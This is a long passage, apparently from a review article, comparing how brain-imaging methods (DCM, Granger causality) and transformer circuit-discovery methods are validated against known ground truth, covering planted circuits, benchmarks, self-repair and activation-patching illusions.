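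Removing the blood response corrected the two results that involved the cortex. It left one result that the electrode recordings did not support, though the evidence for that result was weak (p = 0.046). Results for individual rats were less consistent than these group results.

DCM did well at identifying the cortex as the region that drove the others. Models with the cortex as driver had the most evidence for the group, and when the researchers pooled all the models with the same driver, the cortex also came first in every rat. The best single model had the striatum as driver in rats 3 and 5, although in rat 5 its lead was too small to count as strong evidence. DCM also estimated that the cortex led the other regions by about 1.5 seconds, which matched how long seizures took to spread in earlier electrode recordings.

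DCM picked the right driver in all six rats, which is unlikely to be luck when a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. But the test was easier than most uses of DCM. Seizures are strong and take seconds to spread, while ordinary signals pass between regions in milliseconds. The researchers also chose the three regions partly because their blood responses differed and partly because earlier work suggested what each one did. They left out other regions whose blood volume changed during seizures, such as the cerebellum, in some cases because there were no recordings to check the result against. The study therefore shows that DCM can pick the right driver from three well-chosen candidates, but not that it can find the driver among many regions or recover all the connections between them.

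### When the map shows blood vessels

In the 2011 simulations, lag-based methods did better with hour-long scans than with scans of two and a half minutes. Some researchers therefore hoped that very large samples might make Granger causality work. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, tried this with resting scans of 1,240 people. They tested 264 important points in the brain against 7,266 regions covering the grey matter, or about 1.9 million pairs.

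In 26,602 pairs, one direction of influence was significantly stronger than the other. When the researchers split the sample in half, the same direction was stronger in both halves for all but four of these pairs. This overstates the agreement somewhat, because they had selected the pairs using the whole sample. Across all 1.9 million pairs, the results from the two halves correlated at only 0.30.

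Influence seemed to run from regions near the large arteries that supply the brain to regions near the large veins that drain it. This is the route blood takes, and the pattern held whichever brain network the researchers started from. They found it in one man scanned 100 times, at rest and while watching cartoons, and in 80 people scanned every 0.72 seconds, at rest and during seven tasks.

Webb and colleagues think that blood carries changes in oxygen from one place to another, so a downstream region repeats an upstream region's signal after a delay. They did not measure this directly but inferred it from the location of the effect, which closely matches that of the vessels. In the rats, by contrast, each region's blood responded to its own neurons at its own speed, and correcting for that speed would not remove a signal that arrived from elsewhere. Judging from its equations, DCM's blood-flow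 model would not account for such a signal either, since it treats changes in a region's blood as a response to that region's own neurons. The study did not test DCM.

Zhong, Tong and Chen (2024) point out in *Assessment of the macrovascular contribution to resting-state fMRI functional connectivity* that blood vessels can also affect ordinary correlations between regions. They had previously found that signals in the main artery and main vein of the neck move in opposite directions.

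### Repeatable is not the same as right

Reliability is how closely a method's results agree when researchers repeat the measurement. It is much easier to test than accuracy because the test only requires a second scan. But comparing the scans will not reveal an error that affects both in the same way. If researchers had scanned the epileptic rats again, the blood response in the cortex would presumably still have been slow, so Granger causality on the raw signals would have wrongly pointed to the striatum again.

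In DCM, the winning model tends to be more repeatable than the strengths of its connections. The Parkinson's study described earlier, *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, scanned 15 healthy older people twice, weeks apart. The same model out of 48 scored highest both times, and the models' scores in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.96. Part of this agreement comes from implausible models scoring badly both times, and the top two models' scores were too close for either session alone to distinguish them.

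The connection strengths in that model hardly agreed between sessions. For the baseline connections, the strengths in one session explained at most 13% of the variation in the other. Four of the ten connections changed sign in about a third of people. The researchers suggested that connections can compensate for one another. If so, the connections whose estimates depended most on the others should have been the least repeatable, but the data did not show this. An earlier study had found excellent reliability, but with simpler models and only five minutes between scans.

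Almgren and colleagues had far more scans of each person, with 589 sessions from 17 people and between 8 and about 150 sessions each. They used spectral DCM to study four regions of the default mode network, which is active when people rest. In 94% of sessions, DCM found that one side of the parietal cortex had a clearly stronger influence than the other. In the 16 people who had a dominant side overall, an average of 71% of sessions showed the same side as dominant. That is better than chance, but DCM still often produced a result with high confidence that contradicted the person's other scans. Either people's brains vary a lot from day to day or DCM overestimated the certainty of its results.

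Connection strengths from two sessions with the same person correlated at only 0.39 on average. Changing the radius of the regions from 4 to 16 millimetres barely changed this figure, although it reversed the dominant side in three people. When Almgren and colleagues used each person's average as the prior for every session, the sessions agreed better in 14 of the 17 people. Some of that improvement would have occurred even if the average had been wrong, because the prior pulls all the sessions towards the same values.

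Frässle and Stephan (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of regression dynamic causal modeling*, studied the version of DCM that covers the whole brain. They used two sessions from up to 45 people, at rest and during seven tasks, and estimated about 130,000 parameters for each person. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = (variation between people − variation within people) / (variation between people + variation within people)

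If the variation between people is 3 and the variation between one person's two sessions is 1, the ICC is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. By convention, values below 0.4 count as poor and values of 0.75 or more count as excellent.

Across all connections, the mean ICC ranged from 0.24 at rest to 0.42 in the best tasks. Many of these connections were close to zero, so their variation was mostly noise. Among the 1,000 strongest connections, the mean ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for ordinary correlations between regions. Group-average connection strengths correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between sessions. The method is therefore reliable for describing a group, and fairly reliable for an individual's strongest connections during a task.

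We can't tell from these figures whether the connections exist. Regression DCM assumes the same blood response throughout the brain, so a delay caused by one person's slow vessels may appear in the results as a connection. The same error would recur at the next scan because the vessels haven't changed. The ICC would then be high because the error differs between people but stays the same within each person. This is an inference from how the method works, and Frässle and Stephan did not test for it.

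Low reliability doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, since the brain may have changed between scans. In *Reliability of dynamic causal modelling of resting‐state magnetoencephalography*, Jafarian, Karadag Assem and colleagues (2024) also argue that correlations are a poor way to judge DCM, because they ignore the uncertainty in each estimate and how the estimates depend on one another. The team scanned 14 people with symptoms of Alzheimer's disease twice, two weeks apart, using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that neurons produce. They found that over 95% of the parameters were unlikely to differ between scans taken close together under similar conditions. This is encouraging, but imprecise estimates would also make differences hard to detect.

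### Testing the methods by stimulation

A stronger test is to stimulate one region and see whether a method given only the scans identifies it as the source. In animals, researchers can stimulate a region with optogenetics, which activates genetically modified neurons with light, or with chemogenetics, which uses a drug that affects only the modified neurons. In people, they can sometimes stimulate the cortex directly. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there were very few relevant animal studies, and that recent experiments on the human cortex came close to comparing models inferred from fMRI with the effects of local stimulation but had not yet done so.

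They also describe a simpler check that works with existing scans. The researcher adds the experimental task to the analysis as if it were another brain region. The task can affect the brain, but brain activity can't affect a task schedule fixed in advance, so any arrow the method draws from a region to the task is a mistake. This tests only a few arrows, but the right answer for those is certain.

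Stimulation would test many more but wouldn't reveal the whole network. If stimulating region 1 activates region 3, region 1 influences region 3, but the signal may have travelled through region 2. To find out, the researcher would have to silence region 2 and stimulate region 1 again.

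## Do circuit-discovery methods recover circuits known to exist?

Circuit researchers can build a transformer around a circuit they have chosen, which gives them the ground truth that brain-imaging researchers usually lack. They then run a discovery method on the transformer and count how many of the circuit's edges the method finds.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others combine values from several positions, as attention does. The compiler works in six steps:

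1. Draw the program as a graph, with a node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each one runs after those it depends on.
5. Join them up, giving every variable its own section of the residual stream.
6. Write out the weights.

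One program, like the tiny compiled transformer described earlier, computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An MLP marks each character as 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to and including the current one. For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A compiled network is tidier than one that ordinary training would produce, because most of its weights are zero and no two variables share dimensions in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It seemed to store each item's place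 in the order differently. The researchers therefore no longer knew exactly how the model worked, although they had compiled it so that they would know. They advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method, not as full validation.

### Counting the right edges

Suppose a planted circuit has 20 edges, and a method returns 25 edges, of which 15 are right. Then:

precision = 15 / 25 = 0.60

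recall = 15 / 20 = 0.75

The method has reported ten edges that aren't in the circuit and missed five that are.

Most methods give every edge a score, so precision and recall depend on the cutoff. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a real edge ranks above an absent one. But a high AUROC can hide many errors when the network has many possible edges. Suppose the network above has 1,000 possible edges, and the five missed edges rank just below the 25 that the method returned. The AUROC is then at least 0.99, although 40% of the returned edges are wrong.

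Missing even one edge can reverse the explanation. Suppose a planted circuit has 20 edges, and its component A detects that "Tom" has appeared twice. A adds 1 to the score for "Tom" directly, but it also switches on component B, which subtracts 3, so repeating the name lowers its score by 2. A method that finds every edge except the one from A to B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.95. But in the circuit it returns, A only raises the score for "Tom", so a researcher would conclude that repeating a name makes the model more likely to predict it.

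### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more natural test cases by training a new transformer to imitate a compiled one. They assigned each working part of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new model, and left some of the new model's attention heads unassigned. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

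- **Wrong answers.** The new model should give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- **Wrong responses to swaps inside the circuit.** After an interchange intervention on an assigned component, the new model's output should match the compiled model's.
- **Any response to swaps outside the circuit.** Replacing an unassigned component's activation should not change the output.

The third penalty was new. Without it, unassigned components often contributed to the output, so the planted circuit wasn't the whole mechanism. The 16 models in the main evaluation, which were trained with this penalty, passed both kinds of swap test on 100% of the validation examples. The full collection has 86 models, including one trained on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

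These models look much more like ordinary ones than compiled models do. On the "x" task, the distribution of weights in one layer differed from an ordinarily trained model's by a KL divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. These models are also harder test cases, since for most tasks ACDC recovered edges at least as well from the compiled versions as from them.

Even the true circuit can fail a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with average activations, accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across the 16 models. The 0% was for the "x" task, which counted an answer as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Allowing a difference of 0.25 raised accuracy on that task to 84%. The researchers point out that replacing many components at once can push a model's activations far from their usual values.

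### Which methods find planted circuits?

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep. They calculated the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen task would be higher than another method's on a separately chosen one, counting a tie as half a win. The chance was 91% against EAP, 74% against the node version of subnetwork probing, 56% against EAP-IG and 54% against the edge version. The difference from EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

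EAP's poor result may be partly a side effect of how the researchers trained the models. EAP relies on gradients, which the researchers found were very small, possibly because they had trained each model until it passed every swap test. So EAP might do better on an ordinary model.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested two newer methods in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* The first is a neural network trained on planted circuits to predict the circuits in other models. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, and the middle half of its scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. The second, which they adapted from research on graph networks, had a median AUROC of 0.950.

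There are two reasons for caution. Tan and colleagues tried to plant 30 new circuits, but only eight passed their checks, so the test set favours programs that are easy to plant. A network trained on planted circuits might also learn to recognise signs of the planting process, which ordinary models lack. This second concern is an inference, since the researchers tested only models with planted circuits.

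Finding planted circuits may not require interventions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduced CircuitLasso, which uses regression on recorded activations to find which components predict later ones. It recovered planted circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG. CircuitLasso is closer to what neuroscientists do with brain scans, but it has exact recordings and a known order of computation. Those two advantages may explain much of its success on planted circuits.

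### What the main benchmark measures

Only one of the five models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has a circuit whose edges are known. That circuit, which identifies indirect objects, was planted in the model. The other four are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark has two tracks and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

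For the ordinary models, the circuit track ranks methods by the two summary measures of faithfulness described earlier. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards high performance, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any difference from the full model. Both favour methods that find small circuits that work well, whether or not those circuits contain the edges the model normally uses.

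Results on the planted circuit were quite different from those on GPT-2 small:

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP, with values from altered sentences | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, with average values | 0.28 | 0.78 |
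| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the planted edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss their combined effects. EAP with average values found the planted edges well but produced unfaithful circuits in GPT-2 small.

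The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best overall in the benchmark, but on the planted circuit it tied with information flow routes, a method that checks whether one component's output resembles another's input, without intervening. With just one planted circuit, small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. The gap for exact patching is too large to ignore and suggests that a method can rank first on faithfulness without being good at finding true edges.

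The second track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. For arithmetic, the researchers proposed that models add numbers as people do on paper, with a variable for carrying the one. They tested this by swapping activations between sums. If the model is computing 17 + 25 and receives the carry variable from 30 + 47, which has no carry, it should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method for Llama, distributed alignment search, produced the predicted answer in 66% of cases at the best layer. This track has no ground truth either, because nobody knows whether Llama adds this way. The score could mean that the method only partly found the variable or that the proposed algorithm is only partly right.

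### Better scores on the same measures

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team combined the scores from several existing methods. Another discarded edges whose effect changed from helpful to harmful when the sample of sentences changed, which should reduce the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in repeated searches.

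On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best CPR, which is faithfulness averaged across circuit sizes, rose from 2.30 to 2.43. At that level, the circuits scored the right name above the wrong one by a much larger margin than the full model does. They could help someone find the components that support the right answer, but they describe GPT-2's behavior poorly. The published results give no score on the planted circuit for any of the new entries, so they don't show whether the winning entries were better at finding true edges.

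In *IPE*, the third team (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scored whole paths from input to output and compared the resulting circuit with the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The team recovered 97.5% of the published circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. A method can therefore find the right components and still miss many of the connections between them.

A circuit found by hand is also an imperfect standard for judging these methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tested six methods on the same task. Three methods related to EAP had perfect scores on a patching test but found only 60% to 67% of the published heads. Another method found none of them, and 12 of the 15 components it selected were MLPs. Selecting MLPs isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model needs them and Wang and colleagues didn't study them.

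### Can faithfulness pick out the planted circuit?

A search method can find the right circuit and still reject it if another circuit scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing some edges in the known circuits of ten planted models, keeping each circuit the same size. They also altered published circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models. For each circuit, they compared faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, with how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, for one task, how often it gave a correct answer).

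The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new prompts. This problem was most serious when the researchers set activations to zero. In a planted model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, 72% of the altered circuits scored higher than the planted one but did worse on new prompts. On average, those circuits agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the planted one did.

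The problem was much milder when the researchers replaced activations with values from other prompts. They compared pairs of circuits found by the same discovery method. In the ordinary models, selecting the more faithful circuit meant selecting the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, but the average loss was at most 2 percentage points. In the planted models, this happened in 3% to 16% of pairs, and the average loss was less than half a percentage point.

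Agreement with the full model on new prompts doesn't identify the true circuit either, and a researcher who chose circuits this way would usually have rejected the planted one. EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as the planted ones, but on nine of the ten tasks they agreed with the full model more often on average (99.8% versus 97.3% in one case). On the tenth, both agreed with it 100% of the time.

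Geng and colleagues also found that running only the listed planted edges can leave out contributions that the model uses, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted component. This probably happens because training swaps whole components and never tests individual edges. If so, the AUROCs above measure how well methods match a list of edges that is only approximately right.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

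Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small enough for people to check in full. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers did not plant any circuits. To find the ones the models had learned, they removed as many nodes as possible while the model could still do a task.

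Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early MLP produces one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that records which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Across the 20 tasks, ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance, while ablating only the circuits severely damaged it.

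Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistake. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If the average is high, it treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets instead of one. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They therefore expected the model to fail to recognise nesting in very long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

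That is some evidence that the findings carry over to dense models, but different mechanisms can produce the same mistake. For a more direct test, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places. But the team had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and they changed only one signal in each test, so the results don't show that the dense model uses the same small circuit.

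*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models had an understandable role, but that this was not true of dense models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, which makes them impractical as replacements. Gao and colleagues checked only three circuits by hand, and chose those three because the circuits looked simple.

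### Is the record better than that of the fMRI methods?

The best circuit-discovery and fMRI scores are similar, although the fMRI task was much harder. New circuit methods have a median AUROC of about 0.95 on small planted circuits, and one fMRI method scored 0.95 on a simulated network of 50 regions. Circuit methods use exact activations and are given the direction of every possible edge, which fMRI methods had the most trouble inferring. Given these advantages, the best circuit method's score of 0.81 on the planted indirect-object circuit is not impressive.

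Tests on planted circuits are more realistic than fMRI simulations in one way, because the planted model is a real, working transformer, whereas a simulated scan comes from equations that may not describe a brain. But the objection Smith, Chen and colleagues raised about fMRI simulations also applies here, because a planted model contains only the kind of mechanism the researcher put there. The fMRI methods have also been tested on a natural system, the epileptic rats, in which electrodes showed which region was driving the others. Circuit research has no equivalent test. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers have no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

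Success on planted circuits can help in choosing between methods, but it doesn't justify trusting a method's results in an ordinary model. The models with planted circuits are small, each does only one task, and the circuit is much easier to distinguish from the other components than in an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues measured how often an interchange intervention on one component changed the output. In the model with the planted indirect-object circuit, the median was 99% for components in the circuit, and no component outside it exceeded 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, excluding the first MLP, the medians were 1.4% for components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 0.8% for those outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. A method that recovers the planted circuit may not be able to identify a circuit when the effects are this similar.

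## Does the power to intervene on every component remove the problem?

Even if all the criticisms of DCM are right, they might not matter for language models. Neuroscientists using fMRI can't see neural activity directly and usually can't change it. Language model researchers can read every activation, copy the model exactly, rerun a prompt without noise and change any intermediate value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model completely. They add that the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning.

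### Errors that full access removes

*Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (Reid, Headley and colleagues, 2019) lists things that can make two brain regions look connected when they aren't, including head movement, heartbeat, breathing and activity in regions nobody measured. Language models have none of these bodily sources of error. Their activations are also read directly rather than through a blood response, so the error that made Granger causality pick the wrong driver in the epileptic rats has no counterpart. Researchers can record every component, so missing recordings can't hide a common cause. If components A and B both depend on C, a researcher can change C and watch both respond.

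Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that fit the observations equally well, as they did for the network with two pathways to one answer. But the researchers already knew how that network worked when they chose the interventions.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system that offers the same access. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours". They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input on, then checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame.

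Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling one of another 200 stopped two games, one of another 186 stopped just one, and one of the other 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) Each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, and is not specialised for any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors.

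Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to the average activity of five areas of the chip. The method correctly detected that the registers, which store data, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the reverse influence for Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Blood flow can't explain these errors, although averaging and smoothing the signals may have contributed.

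The lesion test was crude because starting a game involves many operations and the only measurement was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording say lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which code the chip was running. Circuit researchers can do something similar by comparing two sentences that differ in one name. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about ablating components during broad tasks than about patching between matched sentences. But Jonas and Kording also say it would have helped to know that the chip contained adders, so they could look for them, and nobody has an equivalent list of parts for a language model.

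### When other components compensate

The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, but it can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later components restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost.

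Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the right next token. The total effect of ablating it also includes every later component's response. Self-repair is the gap between them:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

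If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. They identified two causes, neither of which requires a component to act as a backup:

- Before calculating its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. This offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.
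- Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the score falls by only 0.3.

The second cause also operates in the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair there to two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which reduce names' scores by less after the ordinary name movers are removed.

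Cancellation is common even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so such correction can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

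A head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2 has no single "importance", because the direct effect measures what the head contributes in a normal run and the total effect measures what the model loses without it. Rushing and Nanda think this difference often doesn't matter when searching for circuits, because the search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest. But they warn that self-repair may be complete on some narrow tasks, as it nearly was for the name movers, and circuit researchers mostly study narrow tasks.

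### Silenced songbirds

Neuroscientists have met the opposite problem, in which an intervention makes a region look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues in which suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once, but permanent damage caused only a passing deficit. The results differed because sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* cites this study among others on a region called NIf, where damage or silencing in adults disrupts song for hours to days. In young birds still learning to sing, silencing NIf makes the song revert to an earlier stage.

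Ablating a head resembles suddenly silencing a brain region, because later components have not adapted to the head's absence. Some of the damage may come from disrupting those components. Self-repair reduces the damage within the same run, while the model's weights stay fixed. The closest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to ablate a head, continue training the model and see whether the behaviour returned. This comparison between ablation and brain interventions is an inference.

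Recovery would not prove that the head had been irrelevant. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that adult songbirds regained a song very similar to their original after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons. The song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, and some brain activity remained abnormal after the song recovered. The recovered song may therefore depend on a different mechanism from the original song.

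Damage to one part can also reveal little when another part can do the same job. *Methods matter*, a guide to techniques for disabling brain regions in animals, reports that stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes move. Permanently destroying one of these regions causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who tested them separately might conclude that neither was necessary.

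### A patch that creates its own pathway

Researchers often want to change one piece of information in a component and leave the rest alone. To do this, they treat the component's activation as a point in space and patch it along a single direction. If v is that direction, with length 1, and p is how far each activation extends along it, then:

patched activation = original activation + (p from the other input − p from the original) × v

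Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can give a misleading result. Their toy network copies an input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

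Suppose the network is processing 1 and a researcher patches from a run on 5, along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, which makes the direction seem to carry the input, but it works by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which never happens in a normal run. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely with their values from the run on 5 would give (5, 0, 1), and the output would stay at 1.

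Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes which name comes first, then patched along it between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. A large fall in the logit difference would mean the patch had changed this information.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
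| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. The same search succeeded in the residual stream, where it found a direction whose patch lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced the drop only to 127.5%, and further tests supported the direction's role.

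Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues had already accepted a version of the first point for the toy network, where rotating the hidden units gives the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one. They said such a rotation would not work in their real examples, because it would have to mix activations from different components.

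Another possible defence of the MLP direction is that the layer might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because their theory predicts directions like this one in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. By that standard, the network does not itself produce the MLP direction's effect. The paper also notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). This comparison is more useful than deciding what counts as an illusion. A direction that has a large effect when the whole layer has none can help someone control the model but is poor evidence of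 how the model normally works.

More generally, an intervention can put the model into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that models were never trained to respond sensibly to such states. They found that zeroing the output of a head that had been supporting the right token can even raise that token's score. Unusual states aren't always easy to spot by their size. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that patching a direction never changes an activation by more than the natural difference between the two inputs, yet it can still activate a dormant pathway.

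### What does an intervention show?

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its role is the operation it performs. Donkey Kong needs certain transistors, but that fact doesn't reveal that they add numbers. Hu and colleagues' five principles amount to a series of questions, and they warn that the method of measurement affects the answer to each:

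- Is this kind of unit the right one for explaining the behaviour?
- Does the system use the information that the unit carries?
- What does the unit do with it?
- How do the units' roles depend on one another?
- Which parts of the explanation still hold under other conditions or in other models?

Interventions can answer the later questions if researchers design them to separate rival explanations. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the motor-planning area in one half of the brain, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both halves, it did not return before the end of the waiting period. Together, the two results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

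Joshi and colleagues set out what different kinds of evidence support, using a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a layer's activations predict refusal | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change works on new attacks |
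| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other requests |

One study classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, a paper might report an ablation and then refer to "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. The proportion is rough because it depends on how readers interpret ordinary words such as "encodes".

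Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further controls, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a model's components. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model with one head ablated, whereas a neuroscientist can never repeat the same moment in a brain with one region silenced. The result still depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Freezing later components measures the head's direct effect, while letting them respond includes self-repair. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, because researchers must know which activations represent honesty before they can test what the model would have done without representing it.

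### Units that have to be learned

Researchers often look for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Rebuilding the activations accurately isn't enough to identify the features. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the features were mixed together, an autoencoder adjusted to undo the mixing would rebuild the activations just as well. Requiring few active features narrows the possibilities but does not guarantee a single answer. Automatically written descriptions of features can also score highly even when the underlying structure is random.

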